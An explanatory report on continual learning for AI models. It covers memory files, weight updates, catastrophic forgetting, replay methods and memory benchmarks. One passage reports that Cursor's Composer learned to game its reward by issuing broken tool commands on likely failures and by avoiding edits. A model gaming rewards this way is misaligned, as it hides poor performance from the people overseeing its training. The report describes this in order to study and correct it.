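# Continual learning and knowledge sharing between AI systems: effects on capability growth and safety

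## What does it mean for an AI system to keep learning after release?

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system's behaviour caused by what it encounters after release, ideally without loss of what it could already do. People learn this way routinely. An engineer six months into a job is far more useful than in the first week, largely because of knowledge that no manual covers. The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants mostly stop learning at release, apart from what they can keep in written notes. Researchers and companies are trying to change that. Because many copies of a model run at once, their work also raises the question of whether what one copy learns can be passed to the others.

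### Training, release and replacement

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a "weight", and a large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance when it makes mistakes. Nobody enters the model's knowledge by hand. In the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Later stages use chosen examples and rewards to turn the model into an assistant.

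Then the developer stops adjusting the weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, guarantees on its customer page *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not change the weights of a model already on sale under a given name, and that an updated version gets a new name. The software around the model, such as the filters that screen for unsafe content, can still change, which sometimes causes small differences in behaviour. A model whose weights stay fixed after release is called a frozen model.

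According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that model's training data ends in January 2026, and the company released the model on 9 June. Fable 5 was therefore about five months out of date at release, and its conversations since then have not changed its weights. Fable 5.1 came next, and then Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* dates to 9 November. Older versions eventually go out of service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, although the company has committed to preserving the weights of the models it retires.

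### Why a lesson normally disappears

A developer runs many copies of a model on different machines, all with the same weights, and one continuous interaction with a copy is called a session. During a session, the model works from the text in its context window, which includes the user's requests, the files it has opened and its own earlier output. Fable 5's context window can hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model's next output depends on both the weights and this text, so a correction early in a session can improve everything after it. This effect, called in-context learning, doesn't change the weights, and the software normally discards the text when the session ends, so the next session starts from the same point as the last one.

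Suppose a firm uses a coding assistant, and the firm's build system (the software that turns source code into a running program) has an undocumented quirk. After any change to a certain settings file, the build fails with a misleading error about a missing library until someone deletes a folder of temporary files. On Monday, the assistant encounters this error and spends forty minutes looking for the library before it tries deleting the folder. For the rest of that session, it deletes the folder first and has no more trouble. In a new session on Tuesday, it looks for the missing library again, and so does another copy of the assistant working for another employee.

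Facts of this sort are common enough that researchers have built a test around them, *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). Its tasks share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase, that only a system with some form of memory can discover as it works through them.

### Where the lesson can be kept

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) classify systems by where adaptation happens. A frozen system does not adapt. Above it are three levels, which a single system can combine.

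| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | A model that treats every query as its first |
| In-context | The text in the context window | Until the session ends | A long chat, or an agent partway through a task |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, files of skills, searchable archives |
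| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the parts of the system connect | Across sessions | Further training on experience from use |

They also state this formally. Let *z* stand for everything the system carries forward: the conversation so far, stored notes, and the weights. Given a new input *x*, the system draws its output from a probability distribution p(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* keeps its release value, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers for every user. In a learning system, *z* changes with each exchange, so that distribution can differ between March and June, or between one customer and the next. Copies that were identical at release diverge because they meet different people and do different work.

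The in-context level is hard to fit under a definition that requires lasting change. In their 2026 essay series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues count it as continual learning when the context is very long, but as a weaker form than a permanent change to the weights. That seems reasonable, because a session that ran for three months would keep the build lesson for that long, which is enough time to matter to the firm.

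Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, is a useful example of the storage level because Anthropic documents its memory in detail. Each session begins with an empty context window, and the assistant loads knowledge into it from two kinds of plain text file. The first, named CLAUDE.md, holds standing instructions, such as build commands. People write it, sometimes from a draft by the assistant, and the team shares it along with the source code. The second kind, "auto memory", holds notes that the assistant writes for itself. Auto memory is on by default in local sessions, and its files stay on one machine.

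Who gets the build lesson depends on where it is saved. If an engineer adds a line about the folder to CLAUDE.md, colleagues will get it when they next fetch the latest code. If the assistant saves the line in auto memory, only later sessions on that machine will have it. The assistant may well save nothing, because it is designed to skip anything it could work out again from the code, and Anthropic lists debugging fixes among the things to skip. The engineer might have to ask it to remember the lesson. Even then, the note is only text for the model to read, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

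At the parameter level, further training would have shifted the weights so that the assistant tends to delete the folder first, and there would be no note to read. The coding tool Cursor (since renamed Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*) already trains its model, Composer, on what its users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method. The company collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no serious loss, it releases the new version to users. A full cycle takes about five hours.

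The folder lesson would probably not survive this process. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches of data, and one firm's temporary files are a tiny fraction of billions of tokens. They are still only exploring how to tailor the model to particular organisations. For now, a method like theirs seems suited to teaching habits that help a great many users, while a local fact is better kept in a note.

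### What counts as learning well

A system can change after release and still be a poor learner. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* treats whether an agent is a continual learner as more or less a yes-or-no question, and the answer is yes if the agent undergoes persistent updates while in use. How effective it is depends on how close to constant the updates are, how efficiently they give the agent useful new knowledge and abilities, and how well they avoid badly damaging the abilities it already has.

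A person who lost forty minutes to Monday's folder error would learn from it the first time. An assistant that changed its behaviour only after five hundred failures would pass the test of persistence but do badly on efficiency. Training on rewards has roughly this problem with rare events. Besides the weights and memory files, Subramani and colleagues list the agent's tools and its scaffold (the ordinary program that calls the model and decides what text to show it) as places where an update can go. The assistant could store the lesson in a tool by writing a short script that clears the folder before every build. The script would work even if the assistant didn't know in later sessions why it was needed.

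The third test concerns damage to existing skills when an update overwrites them. On Tuesday morning, the assistant had lost only Monday's lesson. It had returned to its state at release when the session closed, and a saved note would have prevented the loss. But suppose further training taught it about the build system by changing weights that its database skills also relied on. It would keep the new lesson but be worse at databases in every later session. Opening a fresh session would not help because the damage would be in the weights, so the developer would have to restore a saved version or train the skill back in. Severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting. Written notes cannot remove a skill from the weights. They mostly fail when the system does not load them. Claude Code, for instance, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its auto memory index when a session starts,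 so it misses entries further down.

For a long time, people associated "continual learning" mainly with the problem of new learning overwriting old, and many engineers still do. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses data from Bosch, where models that predict maintenance needs had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations kept entering production while old ones stayed in use, and the machines generated too much sensor data for the company to store it all and retrain from scratch each time. Continual learning methods lowered the study's cost measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. The arrival of a new configuration is easy to recognise in a factory like this, but a general-purpose assistant has no such marker for when there is something new to learn. It may get a build error, a tax question and a love letter in one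 afternoon, and there has to be some way to decide which of them is worth learning from.

### Why a new version is something else

Pacchiardi and colleagues define continual learning so that it covers only systems that adapt to experience continuously and autonomously. This excludes one-off retraining at a user's request. It also excludes new releases such as Fable 5.2, even though that version contains knowledge that Fable 5 lacks and a customer who upgrades every few months might say that the system has learned.

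The short essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a hypothetical developer that gathers successful coding sessions from its users, trains the next model on them, and releases the result every month. It argues that this might produce very powerful coding agents that still could not take over whole jobs, because the training would improve the model's general understanding of the world without giving it a running record of its own situation. This seems right for the build quirk. The firm needs the model to learn the quirk before the next monthly release, and a month of other people's sessions would probably outweigh that lesson in training anyway.

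The boundary is less clear than the essay suggests, though. If the month were shortened to five hours, the procedure would be close to Composer's. Each Composer update is, strictly, a new version that has passed tests before release. But it is also produced automatically from what people did with the previous version, and nobody selects the lessons one by one. It seems fair to call that continual learning, because experience after release drives the changes several times a day.

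### One copy, many copies, other models

Where the first copy keeps the lesson does not determine whether copies at other firms receive it. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that both stored notes and weight changes can belong to a single user or to a central system that serves everyone. When a copy saves notes to an auto memory file on one laptop, only that copy learns. A CLAUDE.md file shared by a team is a small case of pooling, in which many copies of a model can use what any of them has found. Composer's training pools lessons on a much larger scale because it uses every user's reactions to update the same weights.

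Pooling the lesson about the folder of temporary files across firms would do little good. Other firms do not have that build system, an assistant that applied the lesson elsewhere might delete a folder that mattered, and the first firm may not want outsiders to know how its software works. But if the quirk were in a build tool that half the industry uses, thousands of copies of the assistant would each lose the same forty minutes, and one shared lesson would prevent this. Subramani and colleagues observe something similar in AI research, where agents together gain experience much faster than any individual human, yet have not become as good at the whole job as a capable person with years of practice.

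Lessons written as text are easy to transfer between different models. Claude Code can read AGENTS.md, an instruction file that other coding agents also use, and can carry over rules that people wrote for Cursor. Text also transfers between generations of a model, so a firm that moved off Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November could keep its line about the folder. The firm could not have kept a change to the old model's weights in the same way, because such a change has no obvious counterpart in a network with different training. The lesson would need another route, such as distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs.

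As of late 2026, nearly every chatbot and coding agent adapts within a session, and memory that lasts across sessions is also widely used. Training on experience after release is still mainly a research subject, though Composer is a commercial exception. Subramani and colleagues count instruction and skill files as early forms of continual learning, but rate current models as very weak at continual learning overall.

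## How can a model's weights be updated without losing what it knew?

Catastrophic forgetting occurs because a neural network's skills share the same weights, so training that improves one skill can damage another. This is a large part of why developers don't simply let a released model train on each day's work. Further training can also damage the habits that safety training instils. Several methods now greatly reduce forgetting in particular settings, but they usually require more stored data or more computation.

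### Why new training damages old skills

A training algorithm adjusts a network's weights in many small steps. At each step, it runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is higher the worse the network does. It then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. If the batch contains only new material, the loss measures performance only on that material. Damage to an old skill doesn't raise the loss, so nothing in the procedure prevents it.

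Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, using a small network that learned arithmetic. They trained it on sums involving the number one until it got them right, and then on sums involving two. During the second round of training, it rapidly lost the ability to do the sums it had learned first.

Robots can also forget a task gradually. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), researchers trained a robot on a series of food-preparation tasks and retested it on earlier ones. Right after learning one four-step task, it completed every step. After training on one more task, it skipped the steak and did only the two steps with bread. After three more tasks, it still grasped the bread but dropped it off the plate, and after four it completed none of the steps.

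A common measure of such losses is backward transfer, which compares the score on each old task at the end of training with the score just after the network learned it. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, define it for a series of T tasks as

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (acc_T,τ − acc_τ,τ), summed over τ = 1 to T − 1,

where acc_T,τ is the accuracy on task τ after training on all T tasks. Suppose a model learns three tasks, and by the end its score on the first has fallen from 90% to 60% and its score on the second from 80% to 70%. Its backward transfer is −20 percentage points. A positive number would mean that later training had improved the earlier skills.

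### Stability against plasticity

Restricting how much a network's weights change can help it keep what it knew, but a network whose weights hardly change also learns little. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (acquiring new ones).

In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a way to limit some weights more than others, called elastic weight consolidation. It first estimates how much each weight matters to the old tasks. The estimate, F, comes from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information, which is roughly how sharply the network's output probabilities change when that weight changes. Training on the new task then minimises

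L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)².

Here θ stands for all the weights, L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, and θ_old,i is the value of weight *i* before the new training. The second term penalizes the square of each weight's change, multiplied by that weight's importance. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much preserving old knowledge counts relative to learning the new task.

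If a network has one weight, θ, with an old value of 1, and the new task's loss is (θ − 3)², training without a penalty would move the weight to 3. With the penalty and λ = 1, the total loss is lowest where 2(θ − 3) + F(θ − 1) = 0, which gives θ = (6 + F)/(2 + F). If the weight matters a lot to the old task, say F = 4, it settles at about 1.67. If it hardly matters, say F = 0.1, it settles at about 2.9. The new task's loss starts at 4 and falls almost to zero when F = 0.1, but only to about 1.8 when F = 4, so protecting the old skill leaves more than two fifths of the new task's loss.

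In a real network with billions of weights, this penalty works well when the network can learn the new task by changing weights that the old tasks barely use. When the old and new tasks need the same weights, the penalty can only produce a compromise between them.

A network protected against forgetting may still lose its ability to learn new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained on a long sequence of tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton attributes this to training gradually using up the variety in a network's initial random weights. As a remedy, Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps adding a few units with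 fresh random weights throughout training.

Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and in 2026 was building a company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes combining fresh random units with a separate, learned step size for each weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights relevant to it. This resembles Kirkpatrick's penalty, except that the network would learn which weights to protect.

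Javed adds that a developer could not apply these algorithms to an existing language model, because the network has to learn the step sizes along with everything else from the start. Sutton hopes to put the parts together "in the next couple years". The approach is therefore a research plan for future models, and anyone who wants to update a current one needs other methods.

### Mixing old examples back in

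If skills disappear because the training data no longer includes old examples, the simplest fix is to put some back, which is called replay. All the weights can still change, but the training loss now rises when an old skill gets worse.

Replay works well in small tests. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) trained a language model with 2 billion parameters (weights) in stages to manage computing platforms. Without protection against forgetting, the model did no better on one stream of tasks than a method that copied the answer to the most similar training example. With replay, the study's forgetting measure never exceeded 0.07, and the model scored within 0.05 of one trained on all the stages together. The food-preparing robot, when trained with replay, could also still do its first task after learning four more, though it was less precise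 and in one trial a fried egg slipped from its hand.

Replay requires someone to keep the old data and train on it again. In *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026), which concerns models that predict airflow around cars, the researchers had 31 new cases and 332 old ones, and training went through the data 500 times. Using only the new cases meant showing the network 15,500 cases, counting repeats. Replaying all the old ones as well meant showing it 181,500, nearly twelve times as many. For a language model trained on trillions of words, full replay would amount to retraining from scratch. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, call this unsustainable as a routine response to new data. So developers replay a sample of the old data, or have a model generate imitations of it, as one version of the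 robot system did.

Replay sometimes happens by accident, when newly collected web pages repeat older ones. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, further trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages collected after each model's training data ended. Only 30–40% of the page addresses in these collections were new. The rest had been collected before, and their content was often much the same. Five of the six models got better at questions about news from after their cutoff, and five also improved on questions about earlier news. Average scores on thirteen standard tests changed by no more than 0.01.

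Individual answers changed more than these averages suggest. On true-or-false questions about earlier news, 26.0% of the larger OLMo2 model's answers went from wrong to right, while 9.3% went from right to wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 8.2% and 8.5%, so its score barely changed even though about one answer in six did. Some of this must be guesses flipping, since true-or-false questions are easy to get right by luck, and the OLMo2 model lost only 5.7% on multiple-choice questions. Even so, a good average doesn't help a customer who relied on an answer the model now gets wrong.

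This study also shows the trade-off between stability and plasticity. The best learning rate (the size of the training steps) for absorbing news differed about tenfold from the best one for keeping general ability. The result also depends on the new data resembling the old. An assistant's record of a week inside one firm's codebase doesn't overlap in this way with what it learned before, so a developer would have to add the replay deliberately.

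### Changing fewer weights

Another approach leaves most of the network unchanged. The most popular version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to adding sticky notes to a cookbook, and points out that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

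Sparse memory finetuning is more selective about which weights it updates. It needs a model with memory layers, which hold a large table of trainable slots and use only a few of them for any given text. Training on new facts updates only the slots that those facts activate much more strongly than ordinary training text does. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught models new facts and then tested them on general-knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89% after training all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts equally well. However, most existing models have no memory layers, and a skill such as debugging is probably harder to confine to a few slots than isolated facts are.

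*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) restricts the directions in which weights can change instead of the number of weights that change. The weights in one layer form a matrix, which acts more strongly along some directions than others. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, concentrates its changes in the strongest directions, where they do the most damage. Its method, subspace tuning, allows changes only in the weakest directions. Models still learned new tasks well with as much as 99% of the space protected, and forgetting nearly vanished in the largest models.

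Some forgetting also comes from the way the training algorithm treats tokens that are rare in the new data. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. When a developer trains it further on Korean text, English tokens are almost never the right answer, so each training step lowers their probability slightly. The widely used Adam algorithm magnifies these small, persistent corrections into full-sized changes. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced much of the forgetting to the output weights for these rare tokens. A small change to the algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters, without using any old data. Repairing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to operate during training.

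### Training on the model's own attempts

A model forgets less when it trains on text that it produced itself. Researchers call this on-policy training because the data come from the current version of the model. If an engineer writes an example answer in an unfamiliar style, training has to move the weights far enough to make that style likely. When the model learns from its own attempts, training only has to strengthen some of its existing tendencies and weaken others. According to *Towards Continual Learning*, on-policy methods also tend to avoid changing the strongest directions in the weight matrices, even without an explicit rule to protect them.

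Self-distillation uses this effect to learn from comments as well as scores. The model attempts a task and receives feedback, such as an error message. The system then runs the same model again with the feedback in its context window and records the probabilities it now gives to possible words at each point in that attempt. Finally, the system trains the model to give those probabilities without the feedback. The model is in effect its own teacher, and the teacher's predictions are better only because they use the feedback.

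Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, compared this with other ways of learning on the job. Their system collects a model's attempts while it works, stores them temporarily, trains a LoRA adapter on them in the background, and loads the new weights into the running model. In the test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to obey a set of complicated rules while another model, playing a hostile user, tried to make it break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved, so one round of training could not be enough. The defender worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The results are percentages of successful defences, averaged over nine trials, with forgetting in percentage points.

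| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Loss on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2 |
| Earlier examples in the context window | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

Changing the weights clearly beat putting examples in the context window, which gave no benefit. Self-distillation had three times the final success rate of the in-context method and half the forgetting. The system reuses stored attempts for several rounds of training, but training becomes unstable if the attempts come from too old a version of the model. Self-distillation got more out of each attempt, reusing it for up to 50 updates, compared with up to 25 for the reinforcement-learning methods.

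The experiment measured forgetting only as worse performance on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so it would not have detected a model losing its ability to write code while learning to resist attackers. The in-context comparison is also weak, because an 8-billion-parameter model may make poor use of long examples and might have benefited more from well-organised notes. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can learn quickly from about a hundred encounters when an automatic checker grades them all, but much of an assistant's daily work has no such checker.

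A model can also write its own study material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues presented SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. The system fine-tunes the model on those notes, then tests whether it can answer questions without the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing notes that help it answer correctly. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on its own notes. But testing each set of notes requires a separate round of fine-tuning, which took 30 to 45 seconds even for these short passages. The model also still forgot earlier passages as it learned later ones, so SEAL needs another method to protect old knowledge.

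### Layers that change at different speeds

The methods described so far keep the standard design, in which all the weights are fixed while the model is in use. Nested Learning, which Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced in 2025, instead updates some layers after each short stretch of text and others only after a long one. The faster layers can take in new information quickly, while the slower ones hold older knowledge.

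*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in the context window. Both languages have little text available for training. A standard model lost the first language when it learned the second. A model with three levels of speed did almost as well as if it had learned only one. For some of these experiments, the researchers converted an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on 15 billion more tokens, so the idea doesn't always require a new model.

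The extra computation needed to run the model is harder to avoid. The model has to compute weight changes while it answers. A provider also normally saves computation by serving many users at once with one set of weights, and it loses that saving if each user's copy has different weights. The largest model built entirely on this design had 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". That may be too harsh about the translation result, but the tests did not show a model learning new skills in real work.

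### Weight updates in commercial use

Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, on a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues explain that this keeps the training data on-policy or nearly so, meaning that users are reacting to almost the same model that the company is about to adjust.

The company measured the benefit by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but many of them could add up when the cycle runs several times a day. Such averages measure forgetting poorly, because someone who needs a rare programming language once a month hardly affects them. The tests before each release can catch a loss only in the skills they cover.

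Javed regards this as an inefficient kind of continual learning. Updating a model on a single example damages its other knowledge, so Cursor pools examples from many users. If one customer has something specific to teach the model, their examples have to compete with everyone else's for influence on the update. Large batches prevent some forgetting, but the model loses most of its ability to learn from a single event.

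Factories have a simpler version of the problem. In the Bosch maintenance study, for instance, a narrow model had only one kind of prediction to make. Related research at the company addresses the case where nobody can store the old data. The method of Janetzky and colleagues, called ReCL, recovers approximate training examples from the network's own weights. It relies on a mathematical result that, in certain networks, the trained weights approximate a weighted sum of the gradients (the directions of correction) for individual training examples. ReCL starts with random examples x_i and adjusts them, along with the multipliers λ_i, to minimise

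‖θ − Σ λ_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i)‖²,

where Φ is the network's output and ∇Φ its gradient with respect to the weights. The better the match, the more the x_i resemble the lost data, and the system then mixes them into the next round of training as replay.

In the 2026 version of *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues report large gains on standard image datasets and on data from Bosch's precision machining. The mathematics covers only networks with a fairly simple structure, so the method does not carry over directly to large language models. It also raises a privacy problem, because if an engineer can rebuild old data from the weights, deleting the files doesn't fully delete the data.

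### Deciding what to learn from

All of these methods require training examples that somebody has already chosen, and nobody has made that choice in a raw record of an assistant's work. In one session, the coding assistant spent forty minutes looking for a missing library before it fixed the problem by deleting a folder of temporary files. Nearly everything in the record is the wrong approach. Training the model to imitate the session would mostly teach it to look for missing libraries, and rewarding the session because it ended well would reinforce the forty wasted minutes as much as the last command. The useful lesson fits on one line and applies only to one firm's build system.

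Users' reactions are an imperfect guide too, and a model can learn to exploit them. Cursor's engineers at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, since it then avoided a penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward depended partly on its edits and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues found both problems and changed the rewards. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the model is trained on real users than on an artificial test. The second case partly supports them, since monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less, but a subtler habit that users liked would be much harder to notice.

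The choice of training data matters. Öncel and colleagues found that 6 billion tokens of carefully filtered web text taught their models about as much as 40 billion tokens of a broader selection. But filtering web pages for educational quality is easier than judging which of an agent's actions caused its success. The most direct way to find the best records is to train models on different selections and compare them, which is expensive. The first three such comparisons in *From Acting to Learning* (2026) took 238 separately trained models and 15,232 test episodes. No developer could do that for each day's records. Liu's standard for human-level learning would also require a system to gather its own training data from arbitrary new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was trying to solve.

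*RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely in deployment, addresses this difficulty by keeping most new information out of the weights. The model would adapt quickly using external memory, and its weights would be updated only for patterns that had proved stable, with tests before and after to catch lost abilities. The folder lesson would begin as a note and reach the weights only if the same error kept turning up, by which time the developer would have many examples of the fix working.

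## How well do agents learn from written notes and stored experience?

An agent whose weights are frozen can still improve with experience if it keeps records of its work and reads them later. Tests in 2026 show that this works, but unevenly. The best of the twelve systems in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. It had only a full record of its earlier attempts, with no special memory software. Systems that condense experience into notes often store lessons that make later work worse, though some recent methods reduce the damage.

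### The learning loop

After each task, an agent that learns this way gets some sign of how well the work went and saves a written lesson in a memory store. Before a later task, the scaffold retrieves stored text that looks relevant and adds it to the model's context window alongside the new request. For the build quirk, the scaffold would have to retrieve Monday's line about the folder when the misleading error reappeared.

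*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, gives a formal version. One step of learning, of any kind, is

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e).

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *s* for everything the agent retains outside them, such as notes and skill files. The experience *e* includes the agent's actions, their results and any feedback. U is the procedure that turns experience into an update, and the primes mark the new values. If the weights are frozen, this becomes

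U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′).

Any effect of Monday's work on Tuesday's must then come through *s*.

A saved lesson can still fail to help an agent. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes four conditions: the lesson must still be in the store, retrieval must find it, the model must use it, and using it must improve the result. The second condition gets harder to meet as the store grows, because newer entries can push an old one so far down the search ranking that the agent never sees it, even though it is still stored. The survey calls this functional forgetting.

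*CLIN* (2023) presented an agent that did simple science tasks, such as growing a plant, in a virtual world. After repeated attempts at the same task, it scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also wrote reflections on its mistakes. CLIN's memory raised its score on the first attempt at new tasks by 13 points, and updating the memory as it practised them added another 7.

### What agents keep

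The simplest form of memory is a full history, where the scaffold keeps everything from earlier attempts in the context window, including commands, errors and results. Nobody has to decide what to keep, but the text grows with every task until it no longer fits. Well before then, irrelevant material can slow the model down and make it worse at using the relevant parts.

Most memory software therefore condenses the history. Mem0, a widely used system, extracts short facts at each step and later retrieves those that best match the current step. With a notepad, the model condenses the history itself by rewriting a page of notes as it works. ACE maintains a playbook, a document of advice that it revises after each task. Other systems write skill files, each with a procedure for one kind of task. For the build quirk, Mem0 might store only the fact that deleting the folder fixed the build, while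 a skill file might give a checklist for diagnosing failed builds.

Agents can also store programs. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that keeps all its knowledge in a directory of scripts and notes while it plays unfamiliar games. Because people can read the directory, the researchers could count what survived from one level to the next, across 4,786 scripts and 689 level changes. The agent tended to keep the rule it had learned but discard the script it had used to establish that rule, then write the code again when it needed it.

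### Measuring what memory adds

An agent can score high without having learned anything. Suppose three agents each work through forty tasks, and a tester then reruns the last ten with each agent's memory erased. The scores below are invented.

| Agent | First ten tasks | Last ten tasks | Last ten, memory erased | Gain from memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
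| C | 40% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Agent A has the best scores but has learned nothing. Agent B has learned, since it did much better on the last ten tasks with its memory than without. Agent C's scores rose just as much as B's, but only because the last ten tasks were easier. Scores over time would not distinguish B from C, so a test of learning also needs a run with the memory erased.

*Continual Learning Bench* makes this comparison for every problem. Its gain is the score a system gets with its accumulated experience, minus the score the same system gets on the same problem from a fresh start. To combine tasks with different scoring scales, it divides the average gain by the room the system had to improve:

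normalised gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without).

On the last ten tasks, agent B's normalised gain would be (60 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 33%. A system that starts badly can have a large gain and still perform poorly, so the benchmark also includes a reward score that compares every system with the same reference, GPT-5.4 without memory.

The measure is useful only if the tasks can teach the model something it did not already know from training. In one of the benchmark's six tasks, the agent answers forty questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure table names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to fifteen exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the table names and column formats change, so the agent must discard some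 of what it has learned. The other tasks involve monitoring radio channels, forecasting furniture sales, estimating patient survival, playing poker against opponents with fixed habits, and working in an unfamiliar codebase. Two or three specialists checked that each task was realistic and that experience should help with it.

### Plain history against memory systems

The table gives results for three of the models, averaged over the six tasks. "Full history" means the system kept its earlier attempts in the context window. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, ran each task as one long session and condensed the text as it grew.

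| Model | Memory | Normalised gain (%) | Reward score (%) | Cost of a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 | 22.3 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 | 19.0 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 | 3.5 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 | 15.1 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.20 |
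| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 | 4.6 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 | 8.0 | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2 | −5.6 | $15.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4 | −0.2 | $13.30 |

Full history did best overall. On the same model, ACE cost more than three times as much as full history and produced less than half the gain. But Mem0 matched full history's gain on GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than full history on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the margins of error overlap.

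The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the radio task, the agent has to remember transmitters that have gone silent. GPT-5.4 scored 0.51 out of 1 with its full history and 0.22 when it started fresh, while ACE's playbook did not raise the score. In poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands with no memory, and 115 with a notepad. The opponent's style changed four times, so notes about one style may well have hurt its play against the next.

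Full history has an advantage here because the sequences are short, at 12 to 120 problems. The record of a year's work would not fit in any current context window, so an agent that runs that long has to condense its experience. The results suggest that current methods of condensing lose useful detail or add errors. The models in this test came out between December 2025 and April 2026, and newer ones may be better at writing and using notes.

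### Harder work and related tasks

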